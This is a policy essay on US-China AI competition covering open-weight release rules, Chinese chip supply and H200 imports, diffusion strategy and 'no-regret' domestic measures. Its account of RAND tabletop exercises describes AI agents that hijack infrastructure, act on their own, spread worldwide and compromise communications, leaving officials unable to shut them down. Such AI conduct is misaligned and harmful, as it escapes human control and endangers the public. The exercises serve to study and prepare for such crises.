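Promoting American open-weight models works best when AI progress is slow and models are easy to copy. Closed models then stay ahead for only a few months, and open ones become good enough for most work. The United States gives up little by publishing weights, and its companies can still sell chips, hosting and customisation. If copying is hard, the best weights are worth protecting, but releasing weaker models would still attract users while giving up little.

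In a fast takeoff, the danger of publishing a model's weights depends on whether the model is better than what rivals already have. Publishing Ergo probably helped Chinese laboratories little, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it on most tests. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5.2, Chinese laboratories would have gained about three months by Raschka's measure. That is a modest gain at the ordinary pace of research, but if AI had sped up research 20-fold, as in Erdil's example, it would equal five years of research at the ordinary pace.

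Criminals and small states would get the same model, and they have no comparable laboratory of their own. Even if Chinese developers learned nothing from it, the model could be a large improvement for these users if it were cheaper to run or easier to adapt than the open models they already had. Some American companies already keep the strongest models closed while others publish weaker ones. A government could make this mix its policy, although Sullivan and Feldman present the decision as a choice between tightly controlled proprietary models and open-source ones.

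### How far behind the frontier

Several proposals would set stricter conditions for publishing models as they become more capable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests some weights might eventually go only to verified users. The simplest version would keep published models a fixed distance behind the frontier, but any fixed distance works badly if the pace of progress changes.

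If published models had to trail the best models by seven points on Epoch AI's index, then at the recent pace of 14 points a year, defenders would have six months with each new capability before criminals could download it. If progress became five times as fast, they would have about five weeks. Requiring a six-month delay instead would preserve the defenders' time, but at the faster pace published models would be 35 points behind, and few people would want them if better Chinese ones were available.

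Thinking Machines would make the distance depend on evidence about the model and on how well prepared its surroundings are. Access would widen in stages. A limited group would use the model over the internet first, then the public would do so under monitoring, and customers may train it further on the company's servers. Vetted defenders would get access early, and the company could revoke access at any of these stages. It would publish the weights only if the evidence supported that last step, which some models might never reach.

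How long an American developer should wait before publishing a model's weights depends mostly on *D*, the number of months defenders need to prepare for a capability, and *R*, the number of months until someone else publishes weights with the same capability. Waiting protects people only until the earlier of the two, so the useful delay is min(*D*, *R*). If hospitals and power companies need five months to patch their software and an equally dangerous Chinese model will appear in seven, the developer should wait five months. If the Chinese model will appear in three, waiting longer than three achieves little. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, *R* would become very long, and the developer should wait as long as defenders need.

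The comparison has to use the dangerous capability itself, because a model can be average overall but unusually good at hacking. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. These versions did no better than existing open models on dangerous tasks in biology, chemistry and computer security. Developers might also shorten the delay by removing hazardous documents from the training data. In early experiments, this lowered scores on tests of dangerous knowledge without harming unrelated abilities. It will probably work better for biology, where much depends on particular laboratory findings, than for hacking, which draws on general programming skill.

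Comparing each model only with those already available could allow a series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, to end in a model that nobody would have approved in a single step. Thinking Machines recognises part of this problem when it calls the comparison important but not sufficient. A government could add an absolute limit, such as a ban on publishing any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided, whatever others have released.

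The United States has no such limit. In July, Lambert feared in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that new rules would make open models a "permanent second class citizen". The August review framework exempted them instead, so American open models now trail the frontier more because of what their developers can build and choose to publish than because of policy. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that officials might later review open models whose abilities improve sharply, but they would have to test models that are still exempt to notice the improvement in time.

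## China's strategy judged by the same test

The spread of Chinese open-weight models fits a wider government strategy of getting AI into use quickly while relying less on American hardware. In August 2025, China's cabinet published its "AI Plus" policy (State Council, 2025), which directs ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Officials want AI agents and new-generation smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

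The same policy promises support for Chinese AI chips, very large computing clusters and open-source models. It also encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work. The State Council calls AI an "international public good" and offers to help poorer countries develop their own, though it names no budget for this. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030, adds an AI cooperation platform under the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China finances infrastructure abroad.

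China already exports AI models in volume. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) mentions a global usage ranking in which the top six models were all Chinese. But China has few chips to spare for foreign customers, because its own companies can't get enough of them.

### How widely China uses AI

Official figures show that adoption is growing fast. The Global Times reports that China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026) reports more than 700 million by June 2026, or over half the population. These figures count people, while the 70% target counts devices and agents, so they don't show whether China will meet it.

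Much of this use is light. TechNode (2026) reports that people who used AI apps in May opened them about three times a day, for a total of six minutes. In Ding's theory of how countries gain from a technology, factories matter more than chatbots. Xinhua's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) reports that more than 30% of larger manufacturers use AI, but a factory with only one camera that checks for defects could count as a user.

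China's low use of cloud computing is also a weakness for a strategy that relies on AI adoption. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites a cloud utilisation rate of about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. State-owned companies and government agencies have tended to run their own small data centres, which use scarce AI chips less efficiently than a large cloud company would. In the Five-Year Plan, the government tries to fix this by pooling computing capacity nationally and moving organisations onto public clouds.

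### Chinese chips

Wang gives China's total AI compute in June 2026 as 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), up 177% in a year. If the official total counts operations in the usual 16-bit format, it is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, including the equivalent of 1.4 million that China added in that year.

Chinese factories can't have supplied most of that increase. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that they would make fewer than half a million high-end AI chips in 2026. The rest probably came from imported and smuggled chips, or from weaker chips that add to the total but aren't much use for advanced models.

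Quality is improving as well. China's first cluster of 100,000 entirely domestic AI chips was in service by June. If the chips perform like the Huawei and Cambricon chips that Garcia Herrero compared with Nvidia's, the cluster would match 25,000 to 45,000 H100s. That would be enough to complete a training run of roughly 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and no foreign supplier could interrupt it.

Making more of these chips is harder than designing them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, explains that export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, so the manufacturer SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older ones, and each pass can introduce defects. SMIC had reportedly raised the share of working chips on one Huawei line from 20% to 40%, which doubles output from the same number of silicon wafers. But Huawei's AI chips also needed high-bandwidth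 memory from South Korea. The United States restricted that memory in December 2024, though Huawei had six months' warning and built up a stock.

The government helps mainly by giving Chinese chips a price advantage. Charles Sun, another contributor to DigiChina, describes a proposal for officials to deduct 20% from the price of domestic products when comparing bids, so a Chinese server could cost up to 25% more than a foreign one and still win. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay half the normal price for electricity. Paul Triolo adds that bank loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan, or about $500 billion, by the end of 2025, though much of that lending is unrelated to AI.

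### The H200s in Hong Kong

In 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. The Commerce Department wrote the terms into a rule on January 13, 2026. Sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American users or delay American orders. The chips also had to pass through a laboratory in the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips China was expected to make itself.

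Beijing let in very few H200 chips. Officials warned companies not to buy foreign chips unless they had to, and reportedly tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips in a 70:30 ratio. By May, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Several large companies got about 10,000 each.

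In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips would raise China's official computing total by about 27%. At the past year's pace, China would take five months to add that much computing power.

The estimate comes from two unnamed people and may be too high. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is only 80,000 chips.

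Then, on November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026) links the decision to the forced departure of her predecessor, Jensen Huang, and notes that Nvidia set up an export compliance committee the same day. Beijing had acted as if it could always buy the chips later. It may still be able to let in the ones already in Hong Kong, but it can't count on getting more.

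Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the United States allows. The order was worth over $35 billion at list price, about 5% of what the largest American technology companies are spending on AI infrastructure this year. Even a blacklisted university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

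Beijing was therefore rationing American compute. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese chips for inference. Nvidia's hardware and software are hardest to replace in training. Inference will need new chips every few years for as long as people use AI, and Beijing wants Chinese manufacturers to get those orders.

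### Whether China is racing

Sullivan and Feldman's third question was whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption and imitation. Specialists have interpreted the same documents differently.

Some see China's strategy as a bet on diffusion. Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina that the government's 2026 work report didn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It focused on putting AI to use and on leading in open-source models. The USCC (2026), a commission that advises the US Congress on China, observes that Chinese leaders have pressed AI companies to use domestic hardware but haven't pressed them similarly about how they train their models, despite accusations of large-scale distillation. A government content to follow closely behind would probably behave this way.

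Others think China is racing but is held back by a shortage of chips. The economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, up from six in the last one, and finds military language about storming "heavily fortified positions". He thinks the plan has a lot in common with the American AI Action Plan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has openly said he wants to build AGI, and the company has admitted that a lack of chips slows it down.

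The third reading is that Beijing is hedging. In the Five-Year Plan, it promises to "explore" paths to AGI. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and takes the cautious verb to mean that officials aren't convinced today's methods are the only way to get there. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 smartest language models.

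Hedging best describes the government's behaviour, though several Chinese companies are racing as hard as their chips allow. The documents date from March, before the controls on Fable 5 and AI's autumn results in mathematics, so Beijing may have changed its mind since. The import limits are more recent evidence.

The strength of those limits as evidence depends on how likely a racing government would be to impose them. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that Beijing is racing. If a racing government would turn away most of the H200s 20% of the time and a government that isn't racing would do so 60% of the time, the refusal lowers the chance of a race to 25%. But a racing government might also refuse the chips because it fears that Washington will cut off supplies at a worse moment, or because its companies can use American chips abroad. If it would refuse them 40% of the time, the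 chance of a race falls only to 40%.

The refusal is stronger evidence about Beijing's timeline. A government that expected a decisive takeoff by 2028 would have little reason to leave a quarter of the country's compute in a warehouse to help chipmakers who need until the 2030s. If Beijing let all the Hong Kong chips in, American officials should take that as a sign that its forecast had changed.

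### How the strategy does in each future

China's strategy works best if AI progress is slow and copying is easy. China can then let American companies pay for the discoveries, match their results within months, and apply them across its enormous manufacturing base. Cheap open models attract foreign users at little cost to the state.

Even in this future, a shortage of chips could hold China back. Its official computing total is equivalent to one H100 for every 320 users of generative AI. If each user spends six minutes a day with a chatbot, each chip serves one or two people at a time. If each user had an agent working eight hours a day, each chip would have to run more than 100 agents at once, leaving no capacity for training. Some of AI Plus's targets are for the use of agents, so adoption on that scale also depends on solving the chip shortage.

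If progress is slow but copying is hard, China spends years behind the frontier and loses some foreign customers to better American systems. But it gets the time it needs to build up its chip industry, which limits the damage.

The worst case for China is a fast takeoff in which compute decides the outcome. China would enter it with far fewer chips than the United States, and many of the companies it depends on for research would not have enough chips. A fast takeoff in which AI systems are easy to copy would be less dangerous for China, but it would still struggle to run the copied systems in large numbers.

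The date of the takeoff matters even more to China than to the United States, because China's strategy gives up imported chips now for a stronger domestic industry later. In a hypothetical example, Chinese factories make half a million chips in 2026. If Beijing keeps imports out, their output doubles every year. If it imports a million equally good chips a year, their output grows by only 50% a year, because customers are slower to switch to domestic chips.

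| End of year | Total chips, imports refused | Total chips, imports allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 2028 | 3.5 million | 5.4 million |
| 2030 | 15.5 million | 11.6 million |

If takeoff came in 2028, China would have a third fewer chips than it could have had. By 2030 the benefits of the refusal would outweigh that loss, and by 2040, Erdil's median date, the loss would hardly matter.

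The weak point is the assumption that imports slow domestic growth. If domestic output doubled every year with or without imports, importing would leave China a million chips better off each year. Schaefer thinks high-end chipmaking is now an engineering problem that the state can do little to speed up, and Chinese factories already sell what they make. On that view, Beijing is giving up compute for very little benefit. The best argument for refusing imports is that engineers who build everything on Nvidia's software tools have little reason to improve Huawei's, and switching gets more expensive the longer they wait.

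Making all its own chips would also protect China only against being cut off from foreign supply. That protection is most of what it needs in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, China's share of the world's compute matters more, and that share can shrink even as its factories grow. According to the analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027.

### What China's choices do to American hedges

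American officials hoped that selling H200s would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but Beijing's rationing has largely defeated that plan. Selling compute for inference was meant as a hedge, but in China the few chips that got in were used for training, and Chinese suppliers kept the repeat business. The Institute for Security and Technology had already suggested in February that the H200s would serve as a stopgap while Chinese production grew.

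This changes the earlier calculation. With a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, an irrevocable export was worth 4 points on average and waiting was worth 8.8. Both figures assumed that customers who stayed would add 5 points if takeoff was slow. If Beijing makes sure that they don't stay, waiting is still the better choice, but it is worth only 4.8 points on average and exporting now is worth nothing.

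Critics blame export controls for pushing China to make its own chips. According to Rhodium Group, American policymakers had come to accept faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of the controls by early 2025. The usual reply is that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway. It had pursued it for decades and kept going when Washington relaxed the rules in 2026.

The H200 episode supports the reply only in part. Lifting controls in 2026 didn't restore demand for American chips, but by then Chinese officials had spent three years learning that Washington could cut them off. Nobody can know what would have happened without the controls, but Triolo's comparison of the two Five-Year Plans offers a clue. The 2021 plan, written before the main controls, already made semiconductors a priority, but as part of ordinary modernisation. The new plan is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks. The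 controls therefore probably made an existing policy more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. They also kept those chipmakers from getting the best machines. The lack of machines probably matters more for a takeoff before 2030, while the added urgency and customers might matter more for one in 2040.

China's progress will also weaken the American position in other countries, because US-controlled clouds will give Washington less leverage once Chinese factories have chips to export. The American position could improve in open models, however. Chorzempa notes that the Five-Year Plan leaves Chinese companies free to stop publishing their weights, and if they did, American open models would face less competition.

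Diplomacy has so far settled little of this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

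## Measures at home that pay off in most futures

A government can take many measures at home without an agreement with a rival or the trust of its partners, and lists of such measures tend to look alike. In 2025, IFP asked the White House to speed up data centre construction, build the government's capacity to evaluate models, attract foreign AI talent and enforce export controls better. The AI Action Plan, published that July, also covered cybersecurity, worker retraining and biosecurity, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), written by a commission drawn mostly from technology companies, adds power generation, the grid and immigration reform.

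Almost no measure is truly "no-regret", though authors often use the term for measures like these. A more useful test is whether the regret stays small in all cases, with AI advancing quickly or slowly and copying easy or hard.

### Ding's diffusion marathon

Jeffrey Ding, whose history of industrial revolutions supports much of the case for adoption, also wrote RAND's diffusion strategy of September 2025. He expects competition over AI to last for decades, with no clear finish line. He thinks the United States is wrongly preparing for a short race to AGI, which American security officials expect someone to win within a few years, gaining a permanent lead.

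In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding explains that electricity took about four decades from the first dynamo to raise American productivity, because steam turbines and other inventions had to come first. He therefore wants governments to watch diffusion capacity, a country's ability to spread a breakthrough from its best laboratories to small firms in places like Iowa or Qinghai. Most observers look at research spending and university rankings instead.

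Ding (2023) told senators in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that, by this measure, China is far from being a science and technology superpower. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also puts deployment first but concludes that China may already be years ahead, citing its factories, ports and power grids. Both could be right, because a country can automate its ports while most of its small firms barely use the cloud.

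Diffusion depends on people who can fit AI into an ordinary business. The Mercatus Center points out that this work needs different skills from those of a researcher with a doctorate. According to SeedAI's *AI-Ready America Workshop Report*, the United States already has suitable networks, including small business centres, libraries, community colleges and the extension service, but they lack staff and training. CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption* suggests recruiting young people who are struggling to find work.

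Ding's timetable is the weak part of his argument. Four decades from ChatGPT's release in 2022 is 2062, more than 20 years after even Erdil's median date for full automation. If Erdil is right, AI will be able to do the installer's job about halfway through those four decades.

### How the loser of the sprint can end ahead

Ding writes more about what diffusion requires than about the accidents it could cause. Jackson tries to address those accidents in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), a RAND paper from July. The pentathlon is the five AI races that Kahl and Mitre described. Jackson argues that a country wins by accumulating the largest net benefit, which is AI's benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

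Jackson expects such accidents to be routine. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone understands it. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

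Jackson describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits and rising costs: a significant net benefit, a small net benefit, a small net cost and a significant net cost. For the middle two, he compares the winner of the sprint with a runner-up that gets the same AI later but has 5% lower costs. With a small net benefit, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. With a small net cost, the winner's losses grow while the runner-up slowly gains.

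Jackson's graphs have no numbers, but we can calculate when the runner-up overtakes the winner. Let *B* be the yearly benefit, *C* the winner's yearly cost and *D* the winner's head start in years. After *t* years, the winner has accumulated a net benefit of (*B* − *C*)*t* and the runner-up (*B* − 0.95*C*)(*t* − *D*). The runner-up is ahead once *t* exceeds *D*(*B* − 0.95*C*)/(0.05*C*).

Suppose *B* is 100 and the head start is two years. If *C* is 90, the runner-up overtakes after about six and a half years. That takes 42 years if *C* is 50 and more than 350 if *C* is 10. A 5% advantage therefore matters within a politician's lifetime only if accidents consume most of the benefit. The advantage is also easy to lose. When *C* is 90, it adds 4.5 points a year, so precautions that reduced the runner-up's benefit by 4.5% would cancel it.

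Jackson's argument also requires that the loser eventually obtain comparable AI and that the winner's lead not compound. Jackson holds benefits and costs constant. If both grew by more than about 20% a year, with *C* still 90% of *B*, a runner-up that always received what the winner had two years earlier would never catch up. The outcome in Sytsma's model also depends on whether the lead compounds, because a compounding lead defeats most countermeasures. Jackson's case is therefore strongest in a slow takeoff.

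Overtaking the winner also depends on accidents staying mostly in the country that causes them. In Jackson's graphs, the runner-up suffers no damage until it has the technology, but he expects damage to cross borders in the worse futures. If the winner's accidents took 30 points a year from the runner-up during the two-year wait, overtaking would take almost 20 years instead of six and a half. But the winner may also have large debts from the sprint, which his graphs leave out and which would help the runner-up.

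Jackson's remedies mostly concern how people use AI, so they need not slow its development. A company can limit how many orders an agent places in an hour, restrict which systems it can reach, and keep a way to switch it off. Power and water companies can keep manual controls. A data centre can prepare to stop one customer's system without shutting down everyone else's, and local officials can find out in advance whether they have the legal power to disconnect it.

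This changes how a government should promote adoption. The US military has pushed adoption hardest. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a strategy that gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three projects modelled on its flagship AI efforts, and that accepts some safety risk for speed. The armed forces will learn quickly if the systems work, but any flaw the systems share will have spread throughout the military.

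### What officials lacked when time ran short

RAND has rehearsed such failures in its "Infinite Potential" exercises, the series whose first 52 runs Girven described. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, a page about the programme, now reports hundreds of simulations. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people act as the president's national security team, respond to a crisis, and then learn how it has developed.

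*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a game in which a cyberattack hijacks vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players wanted to deter a move against Taiwan if the attacker was China, but they needed China's help at once to lock down networks if it was an AI out of control. They could hardly do both, so above all they lacked a fast way to identify the attacker.

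A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents had acted on their own and spread worldwide. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but had no inventory of them, no plan and no quick way to coordinate with the companies that ran them. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, a channel to Beijing, and communications that the agents had not compromised.

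Players called several responses "no-regret" because these would help no matter who was behind the attack. They included hardening military and civilian networks and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Hardening networks fits the label much better than isolating data centres, which could cut off hospitals and banks. The players themselves said they didn't know what side effects their emergency measures would have.

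*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which players lacked reliable technical judgement. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players struggled to decide whether either claim was credible and how much time they had. Those who thought the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage were ready to bypass normal procedures.

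*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials faced a simulated crisis where criminals misused a model the officials' own state had funded. The officials had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. They had not agreed on a threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to one. They also had no baseline assessment of which infrastructure was most exposed.

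These exercises are better at finding gaps than at ranking them. RAND wrote the crises, so it partly determined what players would need. It classed only 17 of the 50 players in the robot scenario as current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. But the need for independent technical knowledge came up in quite different crises on both sides of the Atlantic, so it is unlikely to be a product of one scenario.

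### Testing models

To meet that need, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) propose in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that CAISI, the government's testing centre, become the lead US agency on AI risks and be properly funded. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary cooperation fails. They warn that a single disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

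Progress is uneven as of late 2026. CAISI tests leading Chinese models, but its early access to American models is voluntary and doesn't cover models that companies keep for their own research.

With better testing, officials might have avoided the June cut-off. They could have compared the jailbroken model with weaker ones themselves, as Anthropic did afterwards.

Testing is most useful when AI advances quickly, because a wrong judgement can then do serious harm and there is little time to correct it. The danger if AI advances slowly is that tests become a routine delay for harmless products. A government can limit this delay by testing at the same time as the developer and letting the release go ahead unless it finds a specific problem.

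### Defences against cyber and biological attack

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, want harder tests that include active defenders, because simpler ones no longer challenge AI agents. But more attackers don't necessarily mean decisive attacks. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, though he expects AI to change some of the reasons for this. Better software, tested backups and separate networks help against both novices and hostile states.

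*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups try to obtain similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI had fundamentally changed the threat from such weapons, and whether to restrict models or pursue particular groups. They ranked disease surveillance and early warning as the most important need, which makes sense whichever side of those debates is right.

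These defences are most valuable if dangerous models are easy to copy, because no government can then control who has them. Even if no AI-enabled attack ever comes, they will help protect hospitals from ordinary hackers and detect natural outbreaks. Jackson makes the same point about biosecurity. At worst, a government will have overspent, though stockpiles and backups need funding every year, which is easy to cut when nothing happens.

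### Electricity and the grid

More electricity lets a country run more chips at home, whether to train models or to serve customers. The Atlantic Council recommends using every available source of generation, modernising the grid and issuing permits faster, but these were still proposals in June 2026.

Building too little power capacity can waste more money than building too much. Suppose a one-gigawatt power plant costs $2.5 billion. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it can run about 670,000 chips, which cost $20 billion at $30,000 each. If the chips' value halves every 1.9 years, matching the pace at which newer chips improve, leaving them idle for a year wastes about $6 billion. Building the plant in time is then worthwhile if the chance of needing it exceeds about 29%. If other customers would buy half the power after an AI plateau, the threshold falls to 17%.

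If AI plateaus, households could still end up paying for idle power plants, much as overestimates of nuclear demand once left American enrichment plants half empty. Governments can reduce this risk by requiring data centre companies to pay for the capacity they reserve, even if they never use it. Transmission lines and faster permits are safer than plants built for a single customer because factories and electric cars need them too.

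### Model weights and chip rules

Protecting weights means keeping few copies, giving few people access to them and limiting how fast data can leave the building. A model the size of GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes, so at one megabyte a second a thief would need more than 17 days to copy it. At that speed, the same link could still carry text to thousands of users. But this limit would also obstruct a company that trains across several sites, because it has to send new weights between them.

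The acceptable delay to research from securing model weights depends on how long rivals would take to catch up without theft. If there is a 20% chance each year that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, the expected loss is 1.2 months a year, so security that prevents it is worthwhile even if it slows research by up to 10%. If rivals would catch up in one month anyway, the limit is under 2%. A faster takeoff doesn't change these limits, because it makes a lost lead and slower research equally more harmful. Weight security is least worthwhile where rivals can easily match a model without stealing it, though a basic level still keeps the best models from criminals who have no laboratory.

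Better enforcement of chip rules requires investigators, customer checks and inspections abroad. It could make a large difference, since an estimated one million restricted chips have reached China. The government has begun to act, blacklisting Megaspeed in November. Enforcement is most useful if takeoff is early, copying is hard and compute decides the outcome, and least useful once China makes enough chips of its own.

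Since November 19, enforcing existing rules has also meant enforcing the licence requirements that alarmed South-East Asia. A government is unlikely to regret catching smugglers, but applying those disputed requirements more strictly may drive away honest customers, which matters more if AI advances slowly.

### Skilled immigration

ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* cites foreign talent as part of the reason the United States leads Japan in computing. Visas cost a government little, and the people who come can help with research, chip factories or adoption. In June 2026, the Atlantic Council still listed uncertain immigration routes among US weaknesses.

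Immigration helps most if AI advances slowly, because recruits then have decades to work and train others. It matters less if AI takes over research within two years. It can also make model weights harder to protect, because more people with access means more possible spies. Controlling access by role, rather than by nationality as the June order did, would address this problem.

### The measures compared

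The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Measure | Cost or progress by late 2026 | Pays most if | Regretted if | Likely regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and grid | Permit and grid reform still on the wish list | Chips are available but power is short | AI levels off and nobody else needs the power | Moderate; low for shared lines |
| Protection of weights | Costs research speed as well as money | Takeoff is fast and copying is hard | Rivals catch up within weeks anyway | Low for basics, higher for strict isolation |
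| Chip-rule enforcement | New rule and blacklistings in November | Takeoff comes before China has enough chips | Checks drive away honest buyers | Low against smugglers |
| Government testing | Voluntary early access; CAISI tests some models | Takeoff is fast | Tests routinely delay harmless products | Low |
| Adoption | Forced pace in the military; civilian networks short of staff | Takeoff is slow | Flawed systems spread together | High without safeguards |
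| Skilled immigration | Reform still on the wish list | The timeline is long | AI soon replaces researchers, or recruits leak secrets | Low |
| Cyber and biological defences | Large gaps in exercises | Dangerous models are easy to copy | No attack comes and the money had better uses | Lowest |

### Whose list is it?

Critics can object that every "no-regret" list contains what its writers already wanted, and there is some evidence for this. The Atlantic Council's commission, whose members included people from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, recommended more research funding, infrastructure and adoption. By contrast, RAND's newsletter *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* gives five steps from Michael Mazarr, who studies what makes societies competitive and helped write RAND's "no-regret" steps. The five include public-sector competence,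 wider AI skills and less bureaucracy, and none concerns power plants, chips or model weights.

Funders may influence the lists too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names RAND among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's focus on racing China, and notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy funded RAND. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. It also published Ding's attack on the racing strategy, which doesn't fit the idea that funders simply control its conclusions.

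The objection about opportunity cost is stronger, because a measure can pay off in every future and still be a poor choice. If a dollar spent on grid lines returns $1.20 in every future and a dollar spent on disease surveillance returns $2, a government that can fund only one will regret choosing the grid whichever future arrives. Model testing, weight security and cyber defence also compete for AI security experts, whom more money can't quickly provide. Smith and colleagues' players observed that most AI talent works in the private sector.

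A list of measures is more credible if people with opposite forecasts support the same items and if it includes the cuts that would fund them. It should also specify when to stop each measure. The Atlantic Council's proposed national scorecard of American competitiveness could help officials decide when to stop, if they set limits before committing the money. For example, they might stop approving new power plants for data centres once a fixed share of the reserved power has gone unused for a year.
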